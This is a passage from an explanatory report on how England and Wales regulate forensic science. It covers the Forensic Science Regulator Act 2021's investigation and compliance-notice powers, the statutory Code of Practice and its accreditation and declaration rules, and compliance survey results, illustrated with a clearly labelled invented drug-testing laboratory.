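None of the usual enforcement powers would have saved the company. An order to stop work would have hastened the crisis. A demand for its accounts might have given the authorities more time to prepare, but it would not have provided the money the company needed. Stricter quality rules could have added to its costs, although the established laboratories argued that proper enforcement would help them by stopping unaccredited rivals from undercutting them. Their argument was reasonable for digital work, where such rivals were common, but the largest suppliers of traditional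 forensics already held accreditation and were still driving prices down in competition with one another.

The Regulator's standards touched on insolvency in one way, by requiring laboratories to have business continuity plans. When UKAS assessed units against the codes, weaknesses in these plans were the second most common area of failure. A better plan might have protected exhibits and data when a company closed. The Regulator was not responsible for keeping suppliers solvent, and it was unclear who was. In the 2021 debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Patel complained that nobody was addressing the fragility of the market and asked the minister who would be responsible for regulating it.

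### Police DNA in crime samples

In the mid-2010s a Home Office unit began comparing police officers' DNA with profiles from crimes on the National DNA Database. By September 2017 it had found more than 1,400 matches, and some investigations were still incomplete. Tully wrote in her annual report that investigators now regarded more than 1,300 profiles, once thought to relate to a crime, as potential contamination from officers. Such a profile could send detectives looking for an offender who did not exist. The risk to defendants was also growing, because two Court of Appeal rulings had made it possible to prosecute on DNA evidence alone.

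Tully could publish guidance and press forces to submit their officers' profiles. Several forces, notably the Metropolitan Police, were far behind, and she blamed a lack of resources. In July 2017 a computer fault also held up checks of new police profiles against unsolved crimes. Months later the Home Office's supplier had no date for a repair, and she could only urge it to give the problem a higher priority.

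A power to compel police forces and their staff to supply DNA would have made contamination easier to spot, because some had not supplied it. Rules had already made this compulsory for police officers. But most contamination results from carelessness or bad luck, which a regulator cannot stop by order. An inspector might have improved how officers handled exhibits, but it was a routine comparison of data that revealed the mistakes.

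Contamination compromised samples from two complainants at a sexual assault referral centre, a clinic where staff collect evidence from people who report an assault. By January 2018 the clinic had carried out most of the recommendations from an investigation. In this case the Regulator lacked both enforcement powers and a full standard to enforce. Her office had published guidance on avoiding contamination in July 2016, but work on the standard had stalled for lack of resources. The statutory Code did not cover medical examinations at these clinics until October 2025.

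### Unaccredited digital work

Police digital units are the clearest case of non-participation. Most missed the October 2017 deadline, and those with some digital accreditation often held it for only part of their work. Twelve were accredited to copy the contents of a hard drive, but only three to extract and analyse the data. Six were accredited for mobile phones and two for processing CCTV. Of the 20 to 30 companies selling digital forensics to the criminal justice system, only four had any accreditation.

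Tully knew about these gaps because accreditation is easy to count, but a missed deadline does not show that a unit's work was bad. She acknowledged that many units had validated their methods and shown that their staff were competent. Still, the assessments that took place found a good deal to correct. Seven organisations withdrew partway through when it became clear they were not ready for accreditation to the codes. Assessment against the codes cost about £7,000 for a well-prepared organisation and about £17,000 for one that needed extra visits.

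After the deadline, Tully could do little more than write letters. She and Debbie Simpson, the responsible chief constable, wrote to every chief officer and police and crime commissioner about the importance of quality standards.

Statutory powers would probably have made the most difference here. Many of the smallest digital firms had no plans to seek accreditation until the Regulator gained such powers. Some police officials told the Home Office review that they had given accreditation and its deadlines a lower priority because she had no statutory powers. A power to demand records would also have helped her find out who was doing the work, and compulsory assessment would have exposed weaknesses in units that had never asked UKAS to assess them.

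A power to stop work would have been harder to use. If the Regulator had banned unaccredited digital forensics in October 2017, most police forces would have lost some or all of their ability to examine phones and computers, and investigations across the country would have stalled. A regulator can plausibly threaten to ban one bad unit, but the threat is much less plausible when most units fall short. The Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, a group convened by parliamentarians concerned with miscarriages of justice, reached a similar view in 2025. It found that even after the Act, the Regulator had been unable to enforce the accreditation timetable "for fear of widespread disruption", according to St John's College, Oxford's *Westminster Commission co-chaired by the President publishes its findings on forensic science*.

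## The powers in the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021

The *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021* has 13 sections. It lets the Regulator demand information from a forensic unit, order the unit to change how it works and, if necessary, suspend its work until it has made the changes.

The duty to write the Code and the power to investigate took effect on 25 July 2022. The Home Office's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2023* (2023) brought in compliance notices and the right to appeal against them on 2 October 2023, the day the Code took effect. The power to investigate extends only to work that the Code covers, so the Regulator could not use it for the first 14 months.

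An invented example shows how the powers fit together. Marlbrook Analytical, a fully accredited laboratory, tests drivers' blood for drugs. A defence expert checks the paperwork behind one driver's cannabis result and finds that a control sample in the same batch gave a reading well away from its true value. The expert reports this to the Regulator.

### A code before any enforcement

Section 2 requires the Regulator to publish a code of practice that lists the activities it covers. The code need not cover every forensic science activity, but the Regulator can investigate and serve notices only about those it does cover. Version 2 of the code covers 36 of the 51 defined activities. For the other 15, which include fire scene examination and the review of cases for the defence, the Regulator can give advice but cannot require anyone to hand over documents. The code covers drug-driving analysis,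 so the Regulator can investigate Marlbrook and serve notices on it.

The Regulator cannot change the Code alone. Section 3 requires consultation with people who do forensic work, then approval by ministers and both Houses of Parliament. Gary Pugh needed about two years from his arrival to get the first version approved. He began consulting on the second in February 2024, a general election delayed it, and it took effect in October 2025. Parliamentary approval is a sensible safeguard for rules that can close a business, but it delays changes to the Code when a failure exposes a weakness.

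Breaking the Code is not an offence, and nobody can sue a forensic unit merely for breaking it. But a court may take the breach into account when it considers the evidence.

### The substantial-risk test

Under section 5, the Regulator can investigate with "reason to believe" that someone may be doing regulated work in a way that creates a "substantial risk" of harming an investigation or of impeding or prejudicing the course of justice in legal proceedings. To issue a compliance notice under section 6, the Regulator must believe that the person *is* creating such a risk. The lower threshold for investigating makes sense because an investigation is meant to find out whether a suspicion is correct.

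The Act does not define "substantial". According to the Regulator's first annual report under the Act (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024), the Code defines a substantial risk as one that is "more than remote or theoretical". A modest but real chance of misleading a court is therefore enough, although most people would take a substantial risk to be a large one. A tribunal could read the word more strictly, since the definition is in the Code and not in the Act. By July 2025 no tribunal had ruled on this, because the Regulator had not served a notice.

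A breach of the Code does not meet the test by itself, because a unit can break the Code without endangering any case. The Regulator may still take a breach into account when deciding whether to serve a notice, and treats it as a reason to look into the risk. A unit that complies in full can also endanger cases, so Marlbrook's accreditation does not protect it from investigation. The faulty control reading is enough reason to investigate, because it suggests that Marlbrook's results may be misleading courts.

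### Whether risk is the right test

Pugh strongly supported the test in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025. His main example was the accredited company whose drug-driving results led to the rescinded prosecutions. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2023* (2025) attributes that failure to a poorly applied scientific method and ineffective quality control. The laboratory could not reliably show that a driver was over the limit. It took a defence examination and an independent adviser to find the cause. If the Regulator could act only on breaches of the Code, it might be unable to act against a laboratory like this one.

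Many breaches do little harm. When Pugh surveyed forensic units in 2023, he found 22 activities with high compliance. Units that fell short in these activities had generally validated their methods and shown that their staff were competent, but their accreditation did not cover all of the work. Stopping these units would have delayed cases for little gain in reliability. Automatic penalties might also discourage units from reporting their own mistakes, which is how the Regulator learns of most problems.

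The main argument against the test is that it creates a lot of work, because the Regulator has to assess the risk at each unit separately. In October 2023 Pugh learned of poor results in proficiency tests (trial exercises) on estimating a vehicle's speed from video. No organisation in the country held the accreditation that the Code required for this work. If a breach had been enough for him to act, he could have ordered all of them to stop or given them a deadline. Instead his small office gathered information from 48 police and commercial organisations and sorted them by how well they were managing the risk. Nearly two years later, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026), some had still not reassured him and he was still considering enforcement. The legal test was probably not the only reason for caution, since a general ban would have deprived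 investigators of evidence they use often.

The outcome of the test is also hard to predict. A laboratory cannot tell from the Act how far it may fall short before the Regulator steps in, and a police unit that is late with its accreditation knows that the Regulator will not issue an order for lateness alone. The 2018 regulations that helped push the fingerprint bureaux into accreditation are much less flexible. Pugh thought that, on a strict reading, they would keep an unaccredited laboratory's fingerprint or DNA evidence out of court.

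The Act requires the Regulator to believe there is a substantial risk before ordering even a small correction, the same test as for shutting down a whole line of work. Parliament could instead have reserved bans for cases of substantial risk and allowed milder orders, such as a deadline to apply for accreditation, for a breach alone.

### From dialogue to a formal demand

The Forensic Science Regulator (2024) published an enforcement policy about six months after compliance notices became available. The policy generally treats the formal powers as a last resort. The Regulator's staff first gather information, often from a manager at the unit, and expect to settle the large majority of problems through discussion and advice. A formal investigation is likely when discussion cannot deal with a substantial risk or when the unit will not engage. The Regulator can skip steps in an emergency, and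 can begin an investigation without telling the unit if a warning might prejudice the investigation.

At Marlbrook, the manager sends a summary of the suspect batch but withholds the raw data because the laboratory's contracts with police forces are confidential. The Regulator responds with a section 5 notice, a written demand that describes the information required and sets a deadline and format. A notice can require documents, other information and spoken answers to questions. Once an investigation is open, the Regulator can look at any of the unit's regulated work, not just the activity that raised the concern. In this notice, the Regulator demands six months of raw data from Marlbrook's cannabis tests and requires its lead toxicologist to answer questions.

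Laboratories can no longer use their contracts as an excuse to withhold information, because the Act overrides duties of confidence. A section 5 notice can therefore also help a laboratory that is willing to share information. Pugh served some notices mainly to give units a legal basis for handing over sensitive case files.

Marlbrook need not give the Regulator anything that the High Court could not compel it to provide, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Marlbrook must withhold anything whose disclosure would break data protection law or certain rules on intercepted communications.

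The Regulator can send the notice only to the person under suspicion, and so cannot use it to obtain records from Marlbrook's customers or its software supplier. On the Act's wording, Pugh could not have used such a notice to obtain Greater Manchester Police's files on Randox unless he suspected the force's own forensic work.

Marlbrook misses the deadline, so the Regulator can now ask a court for an injunction ordering it to comply, or for a temporary injunction if the matter is urgent. Anyone who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks a fine or prison. Marlbrook hands over the data before the hearing.

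The policy also allows the Regulator to serve a compliance notice on a unit that ignores a section 5 demand. This looks legally weak, because the Regulator must believe the risk exists to serve a notice, and the policy itself says the Regulator cannot assess the risk without the information. A refusal to answer might strengthen other evidence, such as Marlbrook's faulty control reading, but a notice based on refusal alone would be hard to defend on appeal.

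### The compliance notice

Marlbrook's data show that its instrument repeatedly misread the control samples and that staff reported the results anyway. The Regulator now believes the laboratory is creating a substantial risk and serves a compliance notice. The notice must give reasons and explain the right to appeal and the consequences of not complying. It bans the laboratory from testing for cannabis until it has revalidated its method. It also gives Marlbrook three months to review its past cannabis results and tell police forces which ones are unsafe. The laboratory can continue its other tests, because the Regulator can limit a ban to the work that causes the risk.

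If Marlbrook ignored the notice, the Regulator could seek an injunction, as with a section 5 demand. If the first notice contained no ban, the Regulator could also serve a second notice imposing one.

The Regulator would normally publish Marlbrook's name, the reasons for the notice, any ban and the steps required. The notice also counts as an adverse finding under the directions that govern criminal trials, so Marlbrook's experts would have to disclose it. For a company that depends on police contracts, the publicity could cost more than a moderate fine. A section 5 investigation is more private, since a unit that complies with the demand does not normally have to declare that it is under investigation.

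Because a notice can change only what Marlbrook does next, the Regulator relies on section 10 to help get a conviction corrected. That section allows information to be shared with other public authorities. The Home Office's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) list the police, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, as likely recipients.

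### Appeals and completion certificates

Marlbrook can ask the Regulator to reconsider, or it can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to decisions by many public bodies. Marlbrook normally has 28 days to appeal. It can argue that the Regulator got the facts or the law wrong, or that the decision, or a particular step or ban, is unreasonable. The tribunal can confirm, cancel or change the notice, or send the decision back to the Regulator.

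The notice remains in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. This keeps doubtful results out of new cases, but a small laboratory could run out of money before it won its appeal. Marlbrook accepts the ban and appeals only against the requirement to review every past result. The tribunal narrows the review to results near the legal limit for driving.

Only someone who has received a compliance notice can appeal to the tribunal. In November 2023 an appeal reached the tribunal even though the Regulator had not served any notices. The tribunal pointed out that "nothing in the Act gives it supervisory jurisdiction over the Regulator". A laboratory that objected to a section 5 demand would therefore have to oppose an injunction or ask the High Court for judicial review. A defendant who thinks the Regulator should have stopped a laboratory has no right of appeal under the Act either.

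Once Marlbrook has validated its method, it can apply for a completion certificate. The Regulator has 14 days to issue one or give reasons for refusing, and Marlbrook can appeal against a refusal. A certificate can cover only some of the steps, so the laboratory restarts cannabis testing while its review continues. A second certificate ends the notice when the review is finished. Marlbrook's experts may still have to tell courts about the notice, because the adverse finding remains on record.

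### Gaps in the powers

The Regulator cannot fine anyone, and ignoring a compliance notice is not in itself a crime. The Act also doesn't give the Regulator a right to enter a laboratory. If Marlbrook had falsified its records, it might respond to a demand for documents by handing over only the false ones. UKAS can make unannounced visits to the organisations it accredits, but not to units that have never applied for accreditation.

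Marc Bailey told the peers in December 2025 that the powers were "adequate", but that he would like to add two, based on his experience of regulating medicines. He wanted more formal recognition of a power to inspect, and penalties scaled to an organisation's size so that a large one could not disregard them. He did not consider the lack of these powers a barrier. Earlier that year, his staff had carried out what he believed was the office's first inspection, as part of an investigation, and had received full cooperation. He described it as closer to a structured visit, made under the Regulator's general powers in section 9.

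Bailey had been in the post for about five months, and his experience of a willing host is weak evidence about a unit that refuses entry. A right of entry seems the more useful of his two additions, because the Randox manipulation escaped routine assessment. Fines would suit companies better than police units, which would pay them from the same public budgets that fund their quality work.

Government bodies are largely exempt from the powers to investigate and serve notices, because sections 5 to 8 of the Act do not bind the Crown. The Act makes an exception for the police, so their laboratories are covered, but several Home Office units are not. Pugh told the peers that the National Crime Agency and immigration enforcement were both exempt and that neither complied with the Code. If he had a concern about such a body, he could inform the responsible minister, offer advice and publish that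 advice, which gave him little more authority over it than his predecessors had over any forensic provider.

The Code also does not cover work done outside England and Wales, even when the results will be heard in an English or Welsh court. Randox did some of its police testing in Belfast, and the Regulator could not serve a compliance notice on a laboratory there today. If Marlbrook moved its instruments to Belfast, its experts would not have to declare whether the work done there complied with the Code.

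In his first annual report, Pugh proposed that the Regulator's functions should cover all forensic work used in criminal cases in England and Wales, wherever it is done. He thought most of it was still done within the two countries, but he had received a referral about an expert based elsewhere. He worried that companies might move abroad to avoid regulation, and that new techniques from outside the two countries, including those using artificial intelligence, would not have to be validated. Bailey supported the change and wanted the law to be clear about police data stored on servers overseas. Enforcing an order against a foreign laboratory could still be difficult, but a court could more easily require an expert who appears before it to declare compliance.

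Pugh also wanted to bring the regulation of fingerprint and DNA work fully under the Act. The Regulator has no role in enforcing the 2018 regulations, so the same laboratory can face two sets of requirements with different consequences. He was also concerned about laboratories in Scotland and Northern Ireland, which had followed the non-statutory codes by choice, because the Act gives the Regulator little basis for continuing to work with them.

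The Act also doesn't cover family court testing, because it defines forensic science activities by their use in criminal cases. Trimega's tests for child custody disputes would fall outside that definition. Ministers can extend the definition by regulations if both Houses agree, and the Home Office gave the civil courts as an example of a possible extension.

A Home Office consultation on biometrics, the use of data such as fingerprints and faces to identify people, could lead to further changes. The outcome is likely to build on the Regulator's existing role, according to the Regulator's seventh newsletter. Bailey told the peers he hoped it would not inadvertently damage the progress made.

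## How the statutory Code works in laboratories and in court

The Regulator can investigate and serve notices only about work that the Code covers, so the reach of these powers depends on how the Code divides up the field. The current version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), is 388 pages long. It defines the 51 forensic science activities and sets out, for each one, whether the requirements apply and how a forensic unit must show that it meets them.

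### Which work the Code covers

The Forensic Science Regulator explained to practitioners in 2023 that whether the Code applies depends on the task, not on who performs it. An officer who downloads data from a phone through a kiosk, a simple extraction terminal, is carrying out a forensic science activity, according to the CPS, while one who takes screenshots of the phone normally isn't. Anyone who does part of an activity counts as doing the activity, and a person working alone counts as a forensic unit. The same rules apply to prosecution and defence experts.

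Version 1 of the Code applied to 34 activities from October 2023. Two more followed in October 2025: the medical examination of people who report a sexual offence, and cell site analysis, which uses phone network data to work out where a phone has been. The Code defines another 15 activities but does not yet apply to them, including collision investigation, voice comparison and running forensic databases. Marc Bailey told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that activities remained outside the Code only because his office lacked time and resources, as it needs experts to help set the standards for each one. Defining the activities in advance at least gives practitioners time to prepare.

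Case review, which means reassessing forensic findings, is also difficult to regulate. It is often done for the defence, but also in unsolved cases and appeals against conviction. Gary Pugh defined it as an activity, to signal that it would be regulated. But the work relies on sole traders and very small firms, and Pugh's last annual report described their funding as very fragile. He had heard that the Legal Aid Agency frequently refused to pay for a second expert to check a reviewer's work. He feared that new requirements could "fundamentally undermine the viability of the current provision".

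His caution is reasonable, but it leaves anyone free to set up as a defence reviewer without anyone having to assess their competence. This is a serious gap, because courts depend on these reviewers to catch mistakes and the Regulator relies on them to report unreliable evidence. The exemption does not extend to new DNA tests, for which a reviewer must follow the Code.

### What a covered unit must do

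Most of the duties come from the non-statutory codes. The most demanding is validation, which means producing evidence that a method is fit for the unit's intended use.

Suppose Marlbrook, the invented drug-testing laboratory, wants to use a new method for measuring cannabis in blood. It first works out what police, prosecutors and courts need from the result, and turns those needs into a technical specification. It also considers what harm an error could do to a case. Before testing starts, it decides how accurate the method must be to pass. Staff then try the method on simulated samples and, where the law and the owners of the material permit, on samples from real cases. Someone who knows the field but did not develop the method should approve the plan.

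If the method fails, Marlbrook must either abandon it or amend it and repeat the parts of the study affected by the change. It must also consider whether reusing the same samples would merely tune the method to those samples.

A laboratory that adopts a well-established method must still check that it can make the method work itself. This protects against laboratories adopting methods carelessly, but it also duplicates a lot of effort. Pugh told the peers that 59 organisations in digital forensics were each validating methods and designing competence schemes separately.

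Marlbrook must also show that its staff are competent when they start a role and regularly afterwards. The Code defines competence as ability "evidenced consistently over time through performance in the workplace", so a degree or a training course is not enough. Experts should take proficiency tests that are as complex as their real cases. Marlbrook must write down its procedures and use internal audits to check that staff follow them. It may have to keep old versions of the procedures for 30 years after anyone last used the technique, which would help a later reviewer work out how the laboratory did a test.

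Pugh added a requirement for each unit to name a senior accountable individual. In a unit with two or more practitioners, this must be someone at the level of a director, partner or chief officer, with the authority to spend money and move staff to fix quality problems. A sole practitioner takes on the role. The senior accountable individual answers for the unit's compliance and for the risks its work creates, and receives any formal demand or notice from the Regulator. UKAS assessors look for a document that sets out these responsibilities and that the individual has endorsed, according to UKAS's *Compliance with the Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code* (2023).

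The role of senior accountable individual suits a field where, as Gillian Tully had noticed, quality depended heavily on whether a local leader cared about it. The role has already helped identify who does forensic work. When Pugh first surveyed digital units, some police respondents mentioned colleagues elsewhere in their force who were ignoring the rules. For the next survey he wrote to the senior accountable individuals, asked about everyone doing such work, and found many more units. It is less clear that naming a leader changes how a force spends its money, because the role carries no penalty of its own and a chief officer has many other responsibilities.

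Units must also report non-conforming work when it could affect an investigation or a trial, attract public criticism or harm the public interest. Work is non-conforming if it falls short of the Code, the customer's requirements or the unit's own procedures. Reportable problems include lost exhibits, failed proficiency tests, criticism from a judge and suspected crime by staff. Once a unit has confirmed a quality failure, it must tell the Regulator at the earliest opportunity, without waiting for a long internal review. A unit can assess the risk itself when deciding whether to escalate a problem, but only the Regulator can decide how serious the risk is for the purposes of the Act.

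### When a unit needs accreditation

For most covered activities, a unit must also hold accreditation. UKAS lists what it has assessed in a schedule of accreditation, which has to name the international standard, the Code and the particular tasks the unit performs. A laboratory whose schedule lists ISO/IEC 17025 but omits the Code does not comply. Accreditation tends to come late in the process because a unit needs a track record before UKAS can assess it.

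The unit must sign a waiver that lets UKAS share relevant information with the Regulator. Without it, UKAS's duty of confidentiality to the unit, which pays for the assessment, might prevent an assessor from reporting concerns to the only body that can order the work to stop.

Some work needs no accreditation. Bloodstain pattern analysts must follow the Code but do not need UKAS accreditation, and front-line police who collect CCTV footage can follow a separate police framework. A unit can use a method outside its accreditation no more than once every three months, if it has validated the method and kept its staff competent. The Code also makes allowances for outside specialists whom a court needs to hear once, such as a materials scientist from a glass manufacturer. They must not have worked on a criminal case in England and Wales in the previous 12 months, and must still use valid methods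 and explain how they have controlled for bias.

### The declaration of compliance

An expert's report to the court includes a short declaration that the expert has or has not complied with the Code. Pugh called the declaration "binary", although there is separate wording for experts who comply while using a new or rarely used method outside their accreditation.

An expert who has not complied with the Code must attach an annex describing the breach and the steps taken to reduce the risk. The annex must cover the competence of the people involved, whether the method was valid and properly documented, and whether the equipment and surroundings were suitable. For instance, a police fingerprint examiner might explain that her bureau has validated its method and tested her competence, but UKAS has not yet assessed the bureau against the Code.

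The duty to declare compliance goes further than the older court rules, which already required experts to declare that they followed their discipline's code of conduct. The declaration under the Code meets that requirement, but it must also accompany purely factual statements, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of Compliance and Non-Compliance with the Code of Practice version 2* (2026). It is not required for oral reports or early written results that help detectives plan an interview or decide what to do next, so police can act on a result before they are told whether the laboratory complied.

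Much forensic evidence first reaches the defence as a short summary, with an invitation to agree the findings. The unit as a whole can make the declaration on a summary, without naming a scientist. A defence lawyer who accepts the summary may never see a full report, so its declaration may be the only warning of a problem.

The wording has caused trouble in practice. Some organisations added their own statements, with titles such as "Forensic Accreditation Declaration". The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations required by the statutory code* (2025) pointed out that these had no statutory basis. Bailey told the peers that a declaration of compliance had turned out to mean different things in policing and in law, and that his office was working on language that would suit both. He also found that experts described the risks of non-compliance inconsistently. The Regulator first published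 guidance on the subject in August 2023 and had reached the third issue by March 2026.

### How a court can use a breach

Section 4 of the Act makes the Code admissible in criminal proceedings and allows a court to consider a breach when deciding "a question" in the case. The Act does not specify which questions, but the CPS expects them to concern whether the jury should hear the evidence or how much weight it deserves.

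The CPS advises prosecutors to consider how much the case depends on the forensic evidence, whether another expert disputes it, and whether the judge could deal with the weakness with a direction to the jury. It also advises them to consider the type of breach. An unsuitable room matters more for DNA work, where contamination is a danger, than for comparing fingerprints. If only one step in the work fell short, it may not affect the issue in dispute.

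This is sensible advice, but the same guidance may make prosecutors too confident in experts who do comply. It ranks evidence that complies with the Code as the most reliable, and it normally allows prosecutors to rely on an expert's declaration without further enquiry. Experts at the accredited laboratory behind the 1,700 rescinded drug-driving prosecutions could have declared compliance even though the results were unsafe. A declaration of non-compliance is more useful to the defence because it gives them something specific to ask about. The Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic units, warns practitioners that such declarations increase the risk of a challenge in court.

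Few challenges had followed by December 2025. Pugh blamed this partly on court backlogs, which would have kept many cases involving work done under the Code from reaching trial. He also thought lawyers were not yet familiar with the new provisions. Limited legal aid for experts is probably another reason. A defence lawyer can read that a laboratory lacked accreditation but may need an expert to explain whether this affected the result. The court rules on expert evidence introduced from 2014 also had little visible effect on appeals.

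Judges told Pugh that they needed to see what the Court of Appeal would do. A ruling could settle how much a breach should count against the evidence and what an annex must contain to make up for it. If the court ruled strictly, judges might well refuse work from units that did not comply with the Code. A similar risk helped push the fingerprint bureaux into accreditation. Pugh thought successful use of the provisions would "bring home to people the potential impact of not complying".

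A strict ruling could also harm defendants. The Code binds their experts too, and small defence firms are among those least able to afford accreditation, so a judge might exclude evidence that pointed to innocence. A lenient ruling would protect those firms but could make the annex a formality. Neither ruling would automatically reopen older convictions, because the Code does not apply to work done before October 2023.

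### How version 2 changed the role of UKAS

Version 2 changed who decides what forensic units must do. The international standards cover many kinds of laboratory, so someone has to interpret them for forensic work. Pugh concluded that accreditation had moved away from the aims of regulation. Fingerprint bureaux, for example, had raised concerns when UKAS changed the scope of their accreditation, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025* (2025).

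The Code now takes priority. The Regulator decides which international standards apply to an activity, how to interpret them for forensic work, and which guidance documents units must follow, whether from UKAS or other bodies. UKAS still carries out the assessments. Its *Technical Bulletin* (2025) explained that units with version 1 on their schedules could ask UKAS to assess them for the move to version 2.

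This is a sensible division of labour, since Parliament gave the Regulator responsibility for the standards. But the Regulator depends heavily on UKAS. Government policy is to have a single national accreditation body, so the Regulator cannot switch to another one if it disagrees with UKAS about how to assess a unit.

Version 2 also makes it easier to regulate without accreditation. Pugh moved the rules on leadership, reporting and cooperation into a separate part of the Code, so the Regulator can now require a unit to follow those rules and a simpler technical framework instead of the whole document. The police framework for CCTV already works this way. Pugh did not extend the approach to any new activities in version 2, but he suggested it for some activities still outside the Code. It might suit case review, where the full requirements could drive people out. Bailey accepts that not everyone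 can achieve accreditation, and his office has been working on alternatives for small providers, including peer review for people who work alone.

The risk with lighter routes is that nobody outside checks the work. The Code allows the Regulator to withdraw a framework that is not controlling risks, but this is a safeguard only if the Regulator finds out in time.

### The crime-scene suspension

The biggest changes in version 2 concerned crime scenes. Version 1 required crime scene investigators to comply with the Code but had no requirements specific to them. Pugh told the peers that the Code was written from "a laboratory perspective", which led to an attempt to treat a crime scene as a laboratory.

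A laboratory can control the temperature, restrict entry and give every analyst the same steps to follow. An investigator at a burgled house may arrive after the owners and several officers have walked through it, and has to decide what to examine first when rain could wash away a footprint. Two competent investigators might reasonably approach the same scene differently.

The assessments were also repetitive. Police forces sent out investigators from 149 sites, and each site needed its own assessment even though a force's forensic department ran the same quality system at all of its sites. Practitioners and chief officers complained, and their concerns reached the Home Secretary. Pugh agreed. He told the peers that the regulation had been "ineffective", and had already listed six areas for change in his second annual report.

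Version 2 has its own rules for scenes. One investigator must take overall charge, make an initial assessment and record a strategy for the examination. The strategy must be clear enough for a colleague to take over or for a reviewer to follow later. If police ask for an examination that the investigator considers inappropriate, the strategy should explain why it was not done. Investigators must control contamination in proportion to the incident. To test their competence, the unit assesses them at a scene with known outcomes and periodically watches them at real ones. It judges them on whether they achieve the expected result, so they need not all take the same steps.

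The investigators' existing accreditation was based on the old requirements, so it could no longer show that they complied with the current ones. Pugh therefore suspended the accreditation requirement from October 2025 until 6 April 2027. Accreditation will then cover each department as a whole, under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection work. In the meantime, investigators must still follow the Code and declare whether they have done so.

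The Home Office expects the changes to save the police about £1 million a year. At least £350,000 would come from making clear that forces need not test each batch of swabs and other supplies that manufacturers already certify as suitable for DNA work. The estimate relies on feedback from the FCN, which has an interest in lighter requirements, and nobody has yet compared it with actual spending.

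Pugh was probably right to make the change, because assessing 149 sites separately against poorly fitting rules took staff time without giving courts much useful assurance. But the suspension leaves 18 months in which no outside body has to check that investigators follow the new rules. It also moves the deadline for crime scene accreditation to April 2027, six and a half years after the original, voluntary deadline of October 2020. If many forces are unready by then, the Regulator will have to decide again whether to insist on accreditation.

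### How long each version took

Each version took more than a year and a half to get from a draft for comment to legal force.

| Stage | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft opened for comment | 14 January 2022 | 12 February 2024 |
| Draft for Parliament published | 26 January 2023 | 20 March 2025 |
| Approved by both Houses | By March 2023 | 14 May 2025 |
| In force | 2 October 2023 | 2 October 2025 |
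| Total time | Nearly 21 months | Nearly 20 months |

FCN's *New framework for footwear coding* (2022) gave the first date for version 1 and announced a second draft. The Regulator then had to hold a formal consultation before sending the Code to Parliament. Pugh had hoped to replace version 1 quickly. In the consultation draft of version 2, the Regulator proposed that the new version take effect on 2 October 2024, but it took effect exactly a year later.

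Parliament took little of that time. Ministers laid version 2 before Parliament on 20 March 2025, and the Lords approved it eight weeks later. Consultation took much longer. The first round lasted only four weeks but drew about 1,230 comments from 96 respondents, 64 of them from law enforcement. Further rounds on fingerprints, drug-driving and biological material ran from August to October 2024, after the general election. After Parliament approved the text, providers had nearly five months to prepare, which the Home Office said was partly to help small firms.

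The Regulator can act more quickly by issuing guidance, which does not need Parliament's approval, though a unit can take another approach if it shows that it still meets the Code. Version 2 also lets the Regulator suspend a requirement, and later restore it, by publishing a report. Adding a binding requirement still means going through the full process. After the poor October 2023 test results on estimating vehicle speed, Pugh sent the courts a detailed warning in August 2024, but extra requirements for this work did not become binding until version 2 took effect, two years after the results.

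## Compliance and enforcement since the Code took effect

When the Act became law in 2021, nobody had a list of forensic units, and the Forensic Science Regulator had no formal record of how closely they followed the non-statutory codes. Gary Pugh, the Regulator, therefore had to identify the units before he could begin enforcement.

Pugh, the Forensic Science Regulator, sent out a pilot questionnaire in October 2022, and 83 organisations replied. In June 2023, after Parliament had approved the Code but before it took effect, he sent a full survey to 165 organisations and received 105 replies. After further enquiries, he counted 90 organisations doing work that the Code would cover. About three-quarters of them carried out five activities or fewer. His office repeated the survey in August 2025, just after he left, and asked about the year to 24 July 2025.

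### Compliance in 2023 and 2025

Both surveys produced an "indicative compliance" percentage for each activity, which is roughly the share of cases in which the organisation said its work met the Code. A unit without the required accreditation counts as non-compliant, even if it is competent. The Forensic Science Regulator sorted the activities into five bands.

| Indicative compliance | Activities in 2023 | Activities in 2025 |
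|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 12 | 13 |
| 75–89% | 10 | 6 |
| 50–74% | 5 | 7 |
| 25–49% | 3 | 4 |
| Under 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 33 |

Twelve activities moved to a higher band between the surveys, nine moved to a lower one and twelve stayed in the same one. The remaining activity, identifying chemical markers, dropped out because nobody reported doing it. The survey method changed too much for these counts to show whether the Code made much overall difference in its first two years, though at face value they suggest it made little.

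In 2023 the Regulator's staff scored an activity on the cases from a single task within it. In 2025 they counted cases across all its tasks, so a unit's score could change even if its work didn't. Suppose a police unit copies data from 300 phones a year without accreditation and analyses data from another 700 with accreditation. In 2025 it would score 70%. In 2023 it would have scored zero if copying was the chosen task, or 100% if analysis was. Units also may not have applied the new method consistently. The Regulator noted that the wording of the 2025 questions might have led a unit that fell short on one digital task to report all its digital device work as non-compliant.

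The respondents also changed, as only 80 of the 136 organisations enrolled on a new online platform replied in 2025, and some that had answered in 2023 did not. When few organisations carry out an activity, one reply can greatly change its compliance figure. Reported compliance for document handwriting fell from above 90% to 63% because a police force discovered that some of its staff were examining handwriting and reported their work for the first time. The two companies in the field still reported full compliance. For the examination of human biological material, such as blood and other body fluids, reported compliance rose from 35% to 99.6%. The Regulator advised caution about that figure as well, because organisations were still working out how to classify and report what they did.

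### The weakest activities

The figure for crime scene examination fell from 43% to 40%. Some organisations struggled to produce such detailed figures, which may explain part of the fall. Forces also had less reason to pursue accreditation under version 1 after Pugh announced in July 2024 that he would change the rules.

Before that announcement, Pugh had asked the senior accountable individuals responsible for scene work what they thought of regulation. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's account, 87.5% said their organisation had prepared effectively, but 92% thought accreditation brought unnecessary bureaucracy, and all of them said it made examinations take longer. However, 58% also said the accreditation process helped them find failures that would have affected cases, so their complaints were more than resistance to outside scrutiny.

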